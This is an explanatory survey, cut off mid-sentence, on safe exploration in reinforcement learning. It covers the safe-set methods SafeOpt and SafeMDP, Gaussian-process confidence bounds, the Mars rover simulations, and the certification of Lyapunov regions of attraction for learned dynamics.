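# Safe exploration within reachable safe states: model-based methods and their restriction to discrete actions

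## Safe exploration and the models it relies on

Safe exploration is the problem of letting a machine learn by trial and error when some errors would be unacceptable. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program steering a robot, for example) acts, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. In one family of methods, the agent keeps a set of states it can certify as safe, takes only actions that lead to those states, and avoids states from which it could not get back. The set starts small and grows as the agent gathers measurements.

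People often say this family of methods works only with discrete actions, such as "one square north", and not with continuous ones, such as a motor's torque, because it relies on value functions. Whether that is right depends partly on the definitions of "safe" and "model-based", which vary among researchers.

### Safety while the agent is still learning

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns that an action is bad by taking it. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) describes the classical agent as one that accepts any short-term loss for long-term gain. This is harmless in a video game but can be dangerous on a physical machine. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) points out that the usual algorithms reach a good policy only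 in the long run, and that the policies they try before then may break the system or hurt someone. A self-driving car, for example, cannot learn by steering randomly, because it would almost certainly crash.

*State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) formally distinguishes safety after convergence from safety during training. Learning produces a sequence of policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$. Safety after convergence requires only the final policy to satisfy the constraint, while safety during training requires every policy in the sequence to satisfy it. Methods that aim at safety after convergence usually penalize violations, so the agent learns to avoid violations by committing some. However, these methods need weaker assumptions, scale more easily, and let the agent look for reward in regions that a cautious learner would never enter.

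Where an accurate simulator exists, the agent can be allowed to crash in simulation. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) observe in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement learning has largely stayed within settings that have such a simulator or good demonstration data. Safe exploration is for the remaining settings, such as driving a rover over ground that nobody has surveyed at close range.

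### States, actions and values

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of states $s$, actions $a$, a transition function $f$, a reward function $r$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If transitions are deterministic, the next state is $s' = f(s, a)$; if they are random, $f$ gives a probability for each possible next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action in each state.

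The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. Splitting off the reward of the present state gives the Bellman equation, here for deterministic transitions:

$$V^\pi(s) = r(s) + \gamma\, V^\pi(f(s, \pi(s)))$$

If every state gives a reward of 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, each state has a value of 10, since $10 = 1 + 0.9 \times 10$. An algorithm can use the equation to compute long-run consequences from one-step ones, by repeatedly updating each state's value from its successor's until the values converge.

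*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) adds a safety function $g$ and a threshold $h$ to this setting. The agent should maximise $V^\pi$ while visiting only states where $g(s) \geq h$, and it knows neither $r$ nor $g$ in advance.

States and actions may be finite or continuous. A finite problem fits in a table. For a rover on a grid with four possible moves, the table has one entry per square, and picking the best move means comparing four numbers. A pendulum's angle and the torque on it vary continuously, so their values can't all be listed. Discretisation makes a table possible by replacing each continuous range with a grid of values, but Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020) note in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that tables grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Ten grid values for each of six state variables already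 make a million states. The Bellman equation also holds in continuous problems, but it is harder to solve.

### Three meanings of "model-based"

Moerland and colleagues define a model as anything that lets an algorithm query the effect of an action in any state, in any order, without first reaching that state. In research on safe exploration, "model-based" refers to three rather different arrangements.

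In one approach, the agent knows the transition function and learns the safety function. Turchetta and colleagues assume that a rover knows which square each move leads to, but not whether the slope on the way is too steep. Wachi and Sui make the same assumption, but in their work the reward is also unknown.

In another, the agent learns the transition function itself. Berkenkamp and colleagues start from a rough prior model $f_0$, such as an engineer's equations for a pendulum with the friction left out, and learn its error $e$ from measurements:

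$$f(s, a) = f_0(s, a) + e(s, a)$$

A learned model can also serve as a simulator for training the policy. Vignola and colleagues draw several plausible versions of the dynamics from their learned model, run a candidate policy in all of them, and require the safety constraint to hold in each before they run the policy on the real system. This overlaps with the previous arrangement, since Berkenkamp and colleagues also use their learned model to estimate long-run costs. But their safety check uses one-step predictions from each state, whereas a simulator chains many predictions together, so errors can build up.

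The sources classify model-based methods differently. Moerland and colleagues count an algorithm as model-based reinforcement learning if it uses a model, known or learned, and also stores a value function or policy for the whole state space; planning over a learned model without storing such a solution does not qualify. Wachi and Sui reserve "safe model-based RL" for Berkenkamp and colleagues and similar work, and place their own algorithm in a separate line of work on exploring unknown terrain. Zhao and colleagues list Wachi and Sui's algorithm under "black-box system dynamics", by which they mean that an algorithm can query the outcome of an action without having the equations behind it. This label therefore conflicts less than it seems to with the algorithm's problem statement, which treats only the reward and the safety function as unknown.

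An agent that knows $f$ can look for a way back by computing where each move leads, but an agent still learning $f$ is unsure where each move ends, so it has to prove by other means that a way back exists.

The letters clash as badly as the words do. The column "Symbol" gives one fixed meaning to each.

| Quantity | Symbol | Turchetta and colleagues | Berkenkamp and colleagues | Wachi and Sui |
|---|---|---|---|---|
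| State | $s$ | $s$ | $x$ | $s$ |
| Action | $a$ | $a$ | $u$ | $a$ |
| Transition function | $f$ | $f$ | $f$ | $f$ |
| Safety function | $g$ | $r$ | none | $g$ |
| Safety threshold | $h$ | $h$ | none | $h$ |
| Prior dynamics model | $f_0$ | none | $h$ | none |
| Error of the prior model | $e$ | none | $g$ | none |

### Why the agent needs a safe seed and some regularity

*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) poses the basic problem of how to learn which actions are catastrophic without trying them. This is impossible without some extra assumption, such as that the agent knows the constraint beforehand or has a fallback action that is always safe. The methods discussed here assume a safe seed and regularity.

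A safe seed is a set of states, or of state-action pairs, that the agent knows to be safe before learning starts. Without one, the agent has no permissible first move. Turchetta and colleagues need only a single safe state, provided that some action leads from it back to itself. Berkenkamp and colleagues require an initial policy that steers the system to its goal from a small set of starting states. Vignola and colleagues require at least one policy whose expected cost stays below the limit by some margin under every version of the dynamics consistent with the prior knowledge.

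Regularity means that similar states have similar safety values, or that similar actions have similar effects. If $g$ could jump arbitrarily from one square to the next, an agent could take a thousand measurements in one square and learn nothing about its neighbor. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) gives a precise version of this argument for a learner that picks one action per round. Suppose that for every action outside a set of safe actions, some candidate constraint function agrees with the true one everywhere inside the set but forbids that outside action. No amount of data from inside the set can rule that candidate out. A learner that must stay within the constraint with high probability therefore never leaves the set, and its loss relative to the best permitted action grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The problem is harder in a Markov decision process, where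 the agent must also travel to whatever it wants to measure.

### Gaussian processes, confidence intervals and Lipschitz constants

Most of these methods quantify regularity with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a predicted value $\mu(s)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(s)$ for every state $s$. The uncertainty shrinks near measured points. A kernel, a function of two states, determines how strongly a measurement at one affects the prediction at the other. The confidence interval for $g(s)$ runs from $\mu(s) - \beta\sigma(s)$ to $\mu(s) + \beta\sigma(s)$, where the multiplier $\beta$ sets the degree of caution.

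Suppose the predicted value at some state is 1.4, the uncertainty is 0.1 and the multiplier is 2. The lower bound is then $1.4 - 2 \times 0.1 = 1.2$, which is above the threshold of $h = 1$, so the agent may treat the state as safe. With the same prediction but an uncertainty of 0.25, the lower bound would be 0.9 and the state would be off limits. A few nearby measurements might then reduce the uncertainty enough for the agent to treat the state as safe.

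A Lipschitz constant $L$ allows a safety judgement about one state to extend to nearby states, because it bounds how fast $g$ can change with distance: $|g(s) - g(s')| \leq L\, d(s, s')$. If $L$ is 0.1 per metre, a state two metres from one with a safety value of 1.2 has a value of at least $1.2 - 0.2 = 1.0$ and just passes. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019) relies only on this kind of continuity, without a Gaussian process. It handles unknown transitions, and its guarantee does not depend on chance. Someone must still supply $L$, and Zhao and colleagues warn that Lipschitz continuity of a system's dynamics is hard to verify in practice.

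The multiplier 2 is an engineer's choice. If the value at a single state really follows the bell curve that the Gaussian process assigns to it, the chance that it lies below the lower bound is about 2.3 per cent. Over 100 independent states the chance that all the lower bounds hold would drop to about 10 per cent. (Neighbouring states are not independent, so the real figure would be less dire.) A guarantee for the whole run needs a larger multiplier. Berkenkamp and colleagues use, for the learned error $e$, a formula that in slightly changed letters reads

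$$\beta = B + 4\nu\sqrt{\Gamma + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)}$$

where $\nu$ is the size of the measurement noise and $\delta$ the acceptable probability of failure. In their experiments they nevertheless set $\beta$ to 2, which protects each state separately and not all of them jointly. Turchetta and colleagues likewise replace the theoretical value by a small constant in their rover simulation.

The safety proofs depend heavily on the two remaining quantities, $B$ and $\Gamma$. $B$ bounds the norm of the unknown function in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. The kernel supplies smooth bumps of a certain width, and the space contains the functions built by adding these bumps together. The norm is large when a function needs tall bumps or many bumps that partly cancel each other. Bounding the norm by $B$ therefore assumes a limit on how irregular the function is, as measured by the kernel.

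$\Gamma$ is the information capacity, the most that any $n$ noisy measurements could reveal about the function. With a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, the formula in Vignola and colleagues gives 2.31 units of information for one measurement, only 0.34 more for a repeat at the same point, and 2.31 more for a measurement at an unrelated point instead. The capacity grows slowly for a smooth function, because most points are related. It grows faster for a function that can change quickly, so the agent needs more measurements before it can certify anything new.

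The main weakness is the need to know $B$. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) examines SafeOpt-type algorithms, which optimise an unknown function while testing only points that a Gaussian process certifies as safe. The rover method of Turchetta and colleagues descends from these algorithms. The 2025 paper considers it mostly harmless to assume that the function belongs to the space, but calls assuming a known number for $B$ "a severe limitation", and experiments with an invalid bound produced significant safety violations. Choosing a huge $B$ does not help much either, because the intervals can become so wide that exploration gets stuck, as *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) explains.

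In the example above, if the safety function has $\nu = 0.1$, $\Gamma = 20$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $B = 2$, the same formula gives a multiplier of about 3.96, and the lower bound falls from 1.2 to 1.004, barely above the threshold. With $B = 3$, the lower bound falls to about 0.90, and the agent is not allowed to go there. *PACSBO* (2024) tries to avoid the dilemma by estimating the norm from data, which still requires an assumption, but a milder one than knowing the norm.

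### Safety in every state and limits on expected cost

The constraint $g(s) \geq h$ applies to each state separately, but much of safe reinforcement learning uses a looser constraint. A Markov decision process with a separate safety constraint is called a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), and *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways of writing the constraint. One of the most popular limits the expected total cost of a run. If a collision costs 1 and the limit is 0.1, a policy that collides once in every ten runs satisfies this constraint but would violate one that applied to every step. The looser constraint is popular partly because it is mathematically convenient. An expected total cost has the same form as a value function, so an algorithm can combine reward and cost into a single value.

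How strict a safety constraint is and when it starts to apply are separate matters. Vignola and colleagues limit the expected total cost in every training episode, starting with the first. Constrained policy optimisation, a widely used algorithm from 2017, also limits expected cost, but Vignola and colleagues class it among the methods that ensure safety only at convergence. Turchetta and colleagues and Wachi and Sui require safety in every state throughout training. Berkenkamp and colleagues do too, but they define "safe" as staying inside a region from which the current policy brings the system back to its goal.

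Wachi and colleagues define the strict version as a constraint that holds with probability one, and they classify the two grid methods as meeting it. But Turchetta and colleagues prove only that the whole trajectory stays safe with probability at least $1 - \delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$, up to one run in twenty may contain a violation even when every assumption about $g$ is true.

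## 2008 to 2016: exploring finite grids without getting stuck

In the earliest of these methods, the agent explored without certifying states in advance. When it reached an unknown state, it handed control to a backup policy, a controller already trusted to bring the system back.

Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, were motivated by gas turbines, which can start to hum at high power and are damaged by heavy humming. They call a transition fatal if its reward falls below a threshold. A state is supercritical if no policy starting there can guarantee to avoid fatal transitions. A state is critical if it is not supercritical but has at least one action that is fatal or leads to a supercritical state. A state is safe if it has no such action.

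In the simulated turbine, a threshold on the present state is not enough to ensure safety. At each step the agent raises the fuel level by 0.05, lowers it by 0.05 or keeps it. The humming is then multiplied by twice the new fuel level, so it rises whenever the fuel is above 0.5. A step that ends with the fuel at 0.9 and the humming at 1 earns a reward of about 3.2, far above the threshold of −1. But the agent can no longer keep the reward above that threshold. Even if it cuts the fuel at every step from then on, the humming reaches 8.9 at the sixth step and the reward is about −1.65. Any other choice of actions makes the humming grow faster.

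Before trying an action, the agent therefore estimates the lowest reward it would meet if it took the action and then followed the backup policy. Where the plant has no trustworthy controller, Hans and colleagues learn a backup policy from data with an altered Bellman equation, which tracks the worst reward to come instead of the sum. For deterministic transitions, with $s' = f(s, a)$, it reads

$$Q(s, a) = \min\left( r(s'),\ \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \right)$$

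In simulation, the agent never caused a fatal transition, either with a ready-made backup policy or with one learned from 324 recorded transitions. The learned policy was worse at rescuing the turbine, so the agent had to turn back earlier and explored a smaller area. The method's weak point is that it estimates the lowest reward without measuring the estimate's error, which Hans and colleagues list as an open problem. If the estimate is too high near the edge of the safe region, the agent could move the turbine into a supercritical state without warning.

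*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014) also relies on a backup policy, but for continuous states and actions. The agent stores past states, each with the action it took and a value. If a new state lies within a set distance of a stored one, the agent repeats the stored action with random noise added. Otherwise the backup policy takes over. This method handled continuous actions before the grid methods of 2015 and 2016 appeared, but it had no proof of safety.

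In García and Fernández's car-parking simulation, more exploratory noise led to more learning but also more collisions. With a standard deviation of 0.0009, the car never hit anything in 500 trials but improved only slightly on its initial policy. With 0.09, it earned a reward of about 6.1 per trial, against 4.75 for the backup policy, but collided 78.8 times on average. When they tripled the noise in the steering itself, the car kept hitting the wall even without exploratory noise. The backup policy takes over only after the agent has entered an unknown state, which is too late if that state is already supercritical.

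### Recovering from any visited state

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) used no backup policy and instead made the ability to return part of the definition of safety. Most exploration algorithms of the time assumed that the environment is ergodic, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other, so the agent can undo every mistake. This assumption fails for most machines that need protection, such as a helicopter, which cannot take off again after a crash.

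Their definition starts from a home state $s_0$ and supposes that someone recalls the agent at a random time $T$. A policy is safe at level $q$ if there is a return policy for which

$$\mathbb{E}\left[ \Pr(\text{the agent gets from } s_T \text{ back to } s_0) \right] \geq q$$

The expectation covers both random transitions and the agent's uncertainty about the terrain, so the agent can recover with probability $q$, not with certainty. The agent must also use the same return policy in every version of the terrain it thinks possible. Suppose the way home runs left in half of those versions and right in the other half. The agent then knows that a way home exists but not which way to turn, and Moldovan and Abbeel rightly count this as unsafe.

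Even deciding whether any policy meets such a condition is NP-hard, which means that nobody expects an efficient algorithm for the general case. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this by translating logic puzzles into maps where the agent can get home only if the puzzle has a solution. They then replace the condition with a stricter one that a computer can handle. The planner works with the average transition probabilities and subtracts a penalty for each uncertain transition. For a move that succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise fails, the penalty is $2p(1-p)$, which is zero when the outcome is certain and largest at $p = 0.5$. In practice the penalty was about twice as large as necessary, so the agent was more cautious than the chosen level required.

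The planner first computes, for every state, a lower bound on the chance of returning home from there. It then looks for the policy expected to yield the most new information while keeping the overall chance of return above $q$. Moldovan and Abbeel solved both problems as linear programs, which they had to solve again after every step because each step revealed something new about the terrain.

They tried this on a simulated Mars rover, in an area of 2 by 1 kilometres divided into 5,000 squares, each 20 metres wide. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could drive into craters and be unable to get out. The entropy reduction in the table measures how much the rover had learned about the heights of the terrain after 15,000 steps.

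| Safety level | Entropy reduction | Planning time per step (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.86 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.94 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.57 |
| No safety constraint | 3,214 | 1.62 |

The unconstrained rover learned the least, because it soon got stuck in a crater. So when mistakes are permanent, safety constraints can keep exploration going rather than slow it down. But planning safely takes a lot of computation, which Turchetta and colleagues cite as a reason for their own approach. At 5.86 seconds per step, 15,000 steps take about 24 hours of planning on a grid of only 5,000 squares.

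Moldovan and Abbeel also object in principle to any method that defines safety by a set of safe states. In their counter-example, a policy that is safe at level 0.8 and a policy that is certain to end in a trap pass through the same state and use the same action. They differ in what they do next and how often, so the state itself can't be called safe or unsafe. This argument is good when each visit carries some risk. It is much weaker when the agent knows the transitions and they are deterministic, because a safe path back from a state then either exists or doesn't, however often the agent has been there.

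### SafeOpt: certifying points nobody has tried

An agent that knows how to return to its starting point still needs to know whether the next square will damage it. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduces SafeOpt, an algorithm that addresses this question in a simpler setting without movement. One of the paper's examples is choosing electrode settings to stimulate an injured spinal cord. Some settings help, others are painful, and similar settings have similar effects. The set of options is finite, and a therapist can switch between any two.

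Here the safety function $g$ is also the quantity that the algorithm tries to maximise. Let $l(s)$ and $u(s)$ be the lower and upper ends of the confidence interval for $g(s)$. SafeOpt starts from a safe seed and certifies an untried option $s$ if, for some already certified option $s'$,

$$l(s') - L\, d(s, s') \geq h$$

Each new certificate can help certify more settings, so the certified set spreads outwards from the seed, but it may not reach the best setting. If a band of painful settings separates the seed from the best setting, a method that never tries painful settings can cross the band only if the Lipschitz condition certifies a setting on the far side. Sui and colleagues therefore guarantee only the best setting within reach, up to an accuracy $\epsilon$.

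SafeOpt picks the most uncertain option among those that could still be the best and the expanders, which are options whose measurement could certify others as safe. To test whether expanders matter, Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a greedy variant that always picks the certified option with the highest upper bound. They drew 100 random functions on a 50-by-50 grid and started from 100 different seeds on each. On average, the greedy variant ended further from the best reachable value. Reaching a high peak sometimes required measuring points with values just above the threshold, which the greedy rule gives no reason to pick.

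The SafeOpt experiments also replayed real data from film ratings and from 351 recorded stimulations of rats with spinal injuries. SafeOpt covered a large part of the reachable options in both datasets. It very occasionally recommended a film that the user disliked, but an ordinary Gaussian process optimiser without the safety threshold did so much sooner, taking four recommendations for one user.

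### SafeMDP: safe, reachable and returnable

A rover has to drive over safe ground to reach the square it would like to measure, and it should be able to leave again. SafeMDP, the algorithm of Turchetta and colleagues, adds these two requirements to SafeOpt's certificates. States and actions are finite, and the agent knows the deterministic $f$ but has to learn $g$ from noisy measurements in the states it visits. The agent's only task is to find out how far it can safely go. Algorithms that also collect reward came later, from 2018.

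Turchetta and colleagues first ask what the best possible explorer could achieve. Their answer uses three operators, each of which turns a set of states into another set. Suppose the agent has learned $g$ to within $\epsilon$ on a safe set $S$. The safe operator adds all states that this knowledge can certify:

$$R^{\text{safe}}_\epsilon(S) = S \cup \{ s : g(s') - \epsilon - L\, d(s, s') \geq h \text{ for some } s' \in S \}$$

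The reach operator adds all states that are one move away from $S$:

$$R^{\text{reach}}(S) = S \cup \{ s : s = f(s', a) \text{ for some } s' \in S \text{ and some action } a \}$$

The return operator takes a set $C$ of states that the agent may pass through on its way back, and adds those from which one move leads into $S$:

$$R^{\text{ret}}(C, S) = S \cup \{ s \in C : f(s, a) \in S \text{ for some action } a \}$$

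One move is often not enough for the way back. Applying the return operator again, with its own output in place of $S$, adds the states that are two moves away, then three, and so on until nothing changes. Write $\bar{R}^{\text{ret}}(C, S)$ for the result, which contains every state with a path back to $S$ through $C$, however long. The explorer may move into the states that pass all the tests:

$$R_\epsilon(S) = R^{\text{safe}}_\epsilon(S) \cap R^{\text{reach}}(S) \cap \bar{R}^{\text{ret}}\left( R^{\text{safe}}_\epsilon(S),\, S \right)$$

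Once there, it can measure again and certify more. Repeating the whole operation from the seed $S_0$ until the set stops growing gives $\bar{R}_\epsilon(S_0)$, the largest region an explorer with accuracy $\epsilon$ could cover.

Because $g$ is unknown, the algorithm uses confidence bounds. Let $S_{t-1}$ be the safe set after the previous round. Round $t$ goes as follows.

1. Classify. Compute the confidence interval for every state and intersect it with all earlier intervals for that state, so that lower bounds never fall and no state loses its certificate. Then certify every state $s$ with $l(s') - L\, d(s, s') \geq h$ for some $s'$ in $S_{t-1}$. Call the set of certified states $C_t$.
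2. Intersect. Keep only those states of $C_t$ that are at most one move from $S_{t-1}$ and have a path back to it through $C_t$. They form the new safe set $S_t$.
3. Find the expanders. These are the states $s$ in $S_t$ for which $u(s) - L\, d(s, s') \geq h$ for at least one uncertified state $s'$. If the value at $s$ turned out to be as high as its upper bound, the agent could certify something new.
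4. Pick the expander with the widest confidence interval.
5. Walk there by the shortest safe path, which Dijkstra's algorithm (a standard method for shortest routes) finds, measure $g$ and update the Gaussian process.

The rounds end when no expanders are left or none has an interval wider than $\epsilon$. The agent thus uses pessimistic estimates to decide where it may go and optimistic ones to decide what is worth measuring.

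### Five states on a line

A simple example has five states in a row, one unit apart, with a threshold of 0 and a Lipschitz constant of 0.5. State one is the seed, with a lower bound of 1.2. The agent can move both ways between states one and two. From two it can also move to three, and from there it can only move forward to four and then five, where the line ends.

State two gets a lower bound of $1.2 - 0.5 = 0.7$ and state three gets $1.2 - 1.0 = 0.2$, so both pass the threshold. State four gets $1.2 - 1.5 = -0.3$ and fails. In the first round the agent admits state two, which is one move from the seed and has a move back. State three is two moves from the seed, so the agent can reach it only in the next round. The agent still refuses it then, because its only move leads to state four and there is no path back. More measurements would not change this, since the agent would be unable to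 return from state three even if state four proved safe.

Adding a move from state four back to state two is not enough by itself, because the way back from state three then runs through state four, whose lower bound is still −0.3. If the agent also measures state two and its lower bound rises to 1.1, state four's lower bound becomes $1.1 - 2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$ and state four passes.

| State | Lower bound from the seed alone | After the measurement at state two |
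|---|---|---|
| One | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Two | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Three | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Four | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| Five | −0.8 | −0.4 |

The agent admits state three because it is one move from state two and the path back to two through state four uses only certified states. The agent must wait another round to admit state four, because that state is two moves from the old safe set. The agent may therefore rely on a state for its way back before it is allowed to go there for any other purpose.

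The expander test is also slightly inefficient because it counts any uncertified state that a good measurement could certify, even if the agent could never return from it. In the example, until the move back to state two is added, the agent may therefore take measurements to certify state four, although this gains it nothing.

### What the theorem promises

Turchetta and colleagues assume that $g$ has a Lipschitz constant $L$ and a bounded norm, and that the agent can get from any state of the seed to any other within the seed. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every state that the agent passes through then satisfies $g(s) \geq h$, and after finitely many measurements its safe set satisfies

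$$\bar{R}_\epsilon(S_0) \subseteq S_t \subseteq \bar{R}_0(S_0)$$

The agent finds every state that an explorer with accuracy $\epsilon$ could find, and includes no state that an explorer with perfect measurements would exclude. They call this complete safe exploration, and to their knowledge it was the first such result for Markov decision processes with a safety constraint.

The proof that the agent stays safe works by induction. It takes for granted that all confidence intervals contain the true values, which a known result on Gaussian processes guarantees with probability $1 - \delta$. If the states certified so far are safe, and some $s'$ among them certifies a new state $s$, then

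$$h \leq l(s') - L\, d(s, s') \leq g(s') - L\, d(s, s') \leq g(s)$$

The middle step holds because the lower bound is below the true value, and the last holds because of the Lipschitz condition, so the new state is also safe. From any state in the safe set, the agent can return to the previous safe set, then to the one before that, and so on back to the seed. It can also reach any admitted state from the seed. It can therefore travel safely between any two states in the safe set, going through the seed if necessary.

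To prove completeness, suppose that the safe set stops growing before it covers $\bar{R}_\epsilon(S_0)$. The list of expanders can then only shrink, and because the agent always measures the most uncertain one, the widest interval among them eventually falls to $\epsilon$. At that accuracy, the agent would have certified any remaining state in $\bar{R}_\epsilon(S_0)$ that borders the safe set, which contradicts the assumption that the set had stopped growing. The process ends because the set can grow at most once for every state in $\bar{R}_0(S_0)$.

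"Finitely many" can be an enormous number, however. The theorem requires the number of measurements $n$ to satisfy

$$\frac{n}{\beta_n^2\, \Gamma_n} \geq \frac{8\, |\bar{R}_0(S_0)|}{\epsilon^2 \ln(1 + \nu^{-2})} \quad \text{with} \quad \beta_n^2 = 2B + 300\, \Gamma_n \ln^3(n/\delta)$$

where $|\bar{R}_0(S_0)|$ is the number of reachable safe states, $\Gamma_n$ the information capacity, $\nu$ the size of the noise, and $B$ here a bound on the squared norm. With a capacity of 20 and $\delta = 0.05$, the multiplier $\beta_n$ is about 1,600 after 100 measurements. The formula of Berkenkamp and colleagues gave about 4 for the same capacity and failure probability. For 1,000 reachable states, noise of 0.1 and an accuracy of 0.1, the required number of measurements comes to about $10^{15}$, even if the capacity stays at 20. The theorem is best read as a proof that the agent will not get stuck or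 stop early for want of the right rule. Nobody could use it to budget a mission. The required number also grows at least in proportion to the number of states, which matters for anyone who wants to use a finer grid.

### The rover on Mars

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP in simulation on a 120 by 70 metre patch of Mars, using heights from the HiRISE camera in Mars orbit. They divided the patch into 8,400 one-metre squares, and the rover can move up, down, left or right between them. It starts on fairly flat ground between a hill it can't climb and a crater it couldn't leave if it entered.

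Safety in this experiment depends on the move rather than just the square, since the same slope may be safe to descend but too steep to climb. To represent this in the algorithm, Turchetta and colleagues add an extra state for every action in every square. The rover passes through this state on the way to the next square, and the state holds the move's safety value. With four actions, this turns 8,400 squares into as many as 42,000 states.

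The safety value of a move is the height of the old square minus the height of the new one. The rover can climb 30 degrees, but the threshold is set at 25 degrees as a precaution, which allows a rise of about 0.47 metres per move. Descents always pass, however steep, so each step down into the crater counts as safe, and only the return test keeps the rover out.

They ran each method for 525 measurements or until it attempted its first unsafe move. SafeMDP explored more than 80 per cent of the safely reachable area and attempted none. The other methods each leave something out, which makes the comparison informative:

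- Without the return test, the rover soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target.
- Without the safety threshold, it treated every square as accessible, drove across the rim of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move.
- Without expanders, it measured whichever safe move was most uncertain. It stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area.
- With random moves, it explored for a while and then attempted an unsafe one.

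This is good evidence that the return test and the threshold serve separate purposes and that expanders save many measurements. It is weaker evidence for the theorem. Turchetta and colleagues certified moves directly from the lower bounds of the Gaussian process and used the Lipschitz constant only to find expanders. They also replaced the theoretical multiplier with a constant of only about 1.4 (they set $\beta_n^2$ to 2). They had to tune the Gaussian process to get exploration that was both safe and reasonably wide, and it isn't obvious how an operator would do that for unsurveyed ground. The result comes from a single patch of terrain and a single starting area.

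The 80 per cent figure also can't be compared with Moldovan and Abbeel's earlier results, even though both rovers explored terrain around the same coordinates. Moldovan and Abbeel used squares 20 metres wide and a rover that could climb slopes of only 5 degrees, and they measured information instead of area.

In all of these SafeMDP runs, a safe move took the rover exactly to the square it aimed for. On loose sand, a wheel can slip and leave the rover somewhere else, and the certified path back may not start from that spot.

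## 2017: a learned dynamics model and a certified region of attraction

When a rover may slip, a rule that gives a suitable action for every nearby state is more useful than a path, because the rule still applies if the rover ends up slightly off the path. Berkenkamp and colleagues use a policy as this rule, and they let the agent visit any state from which it can prove that its current policy would bring the system back to a goal state, such as a pendulum balanced upright.

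Time runs in discrete steps, but states and actions are continuous. The agent uses a Gaussian process to learn the error $e$ of its prior model $f_0$ from noisy measurements of where the system went. The true dynamics are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same effect, even though the agent can't predict that effect exactly. This holds for a wheel that always slips by the same amount on the same slope, but not for one that slips at random.

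In this method, a state is safe if it belongs to the current policy's region of attraction, the set of states from which the policy keeps the system inside the set and makes it converge to the goal. This definition uses no safety function $g$. It makes safety depend on the policy as well as the state, so a poorly chosen policy update could make a safe state unsafe.

An engineer may also want limits on the states. Berkenkamp (2019), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that neither stability nor staying within such limits implies the other. A pendulum could return to upright from a wide swing and still hit a wall on the way. But if the certified region lies within the permitted states, the system also stays within the limits, because it never leaves the region.

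### Proving convergence one step at a time

Nobody can check convergence by following every trajectory forever. A method that Aleksandr Lyapunov published in 1892 replaces this with a condition on single steps. It needs a Lyapunov function $v$, which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. For a number $c > 0$, the level set $V(c)$ contains all states with $v(s) \leq c$. If

$$v(f(s, \pi(s))) < v(s)$$

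for every state in $V(c)$ except the goal, then $V(c)$ is a region of attraction. The system can't leave the set, because leaving would require $v$ to rise above $c$, and it has to keep going downhill until it reaches the only point where $v$ is zero.

For example, a system with one state variable might move from $s$ to $0.5s + s^3$ under a fixed policy, with $v(s) = s^2$. From 0.6 the system moves to 0.516, which is closer to the goal at zero. From 0.8 it moves to 0.912, then to about 1.21, and never comes back. The decrease condition holds wherever $s^2 < 0.5$, so every level set with $c$ below 0.5 is a region of attraction.

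Finding a suitable $v$ is difficult. For a mechanical system, kinetic plus potential energy is often a good candidate, since friction and a sensible controller both reduce it. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume in their theorems that $v$ is given.

*Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues, 2016) had earlier applied this idea to an uncertain system with a fixed policy. The test system was a simulated pendulum that weighs 0.15 kilograms and can't recover once it leans more than 30 degrees. The prior model was linear, left out friction and made the pendulum 0.05 kilograms too light. The region of attraction computed from this model alone included states from which the simulated pendulum would fall. The algorithm started with a region of angles up to 5 degrees and speeds up to 10 degrees per second, and measured the dynamics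 wherever they were most uncertain inside the certified region. After 100 measurements, the certified region had grown but was still inside the true region of attraction.

The 2017 method also learns the policy, and it works in discrete time, so the agent only has to measure states, not their rates of change.

### Checking a continuous space on a grid

The agent doesn't know $f$, so it can't compute $v(f(s, a))$ exactly. It can compute an interval. Let $\mu(s, a)$ be the predicted next state, $\sigma(s, a)$ the uncertainty, summed over the state variables, and $\beta$ the confidence multiplier. Because $v$ changes by at most $L_v$ per unit of distance, an upper bound on the next value is

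$$u(s, a) = v(\mu(s, a)) + L_v\, \beta\, \sigma(s, a)$$

and the lower bound $l(s, a)$ has a minus sign instead. The agent would like to check that $u(s, \pi(s)) < v(s)$ for all states in a level set, but there are infinitely many of them. It therefore checks a finite grid of states, spaced so that every state is within a distance $\tau$ of a grid point, and demands a larger decrease than it needs. (Distances here are the sums of the differences in each state variable.) Theorem 2 requires, at every grid state in $V(c)$,

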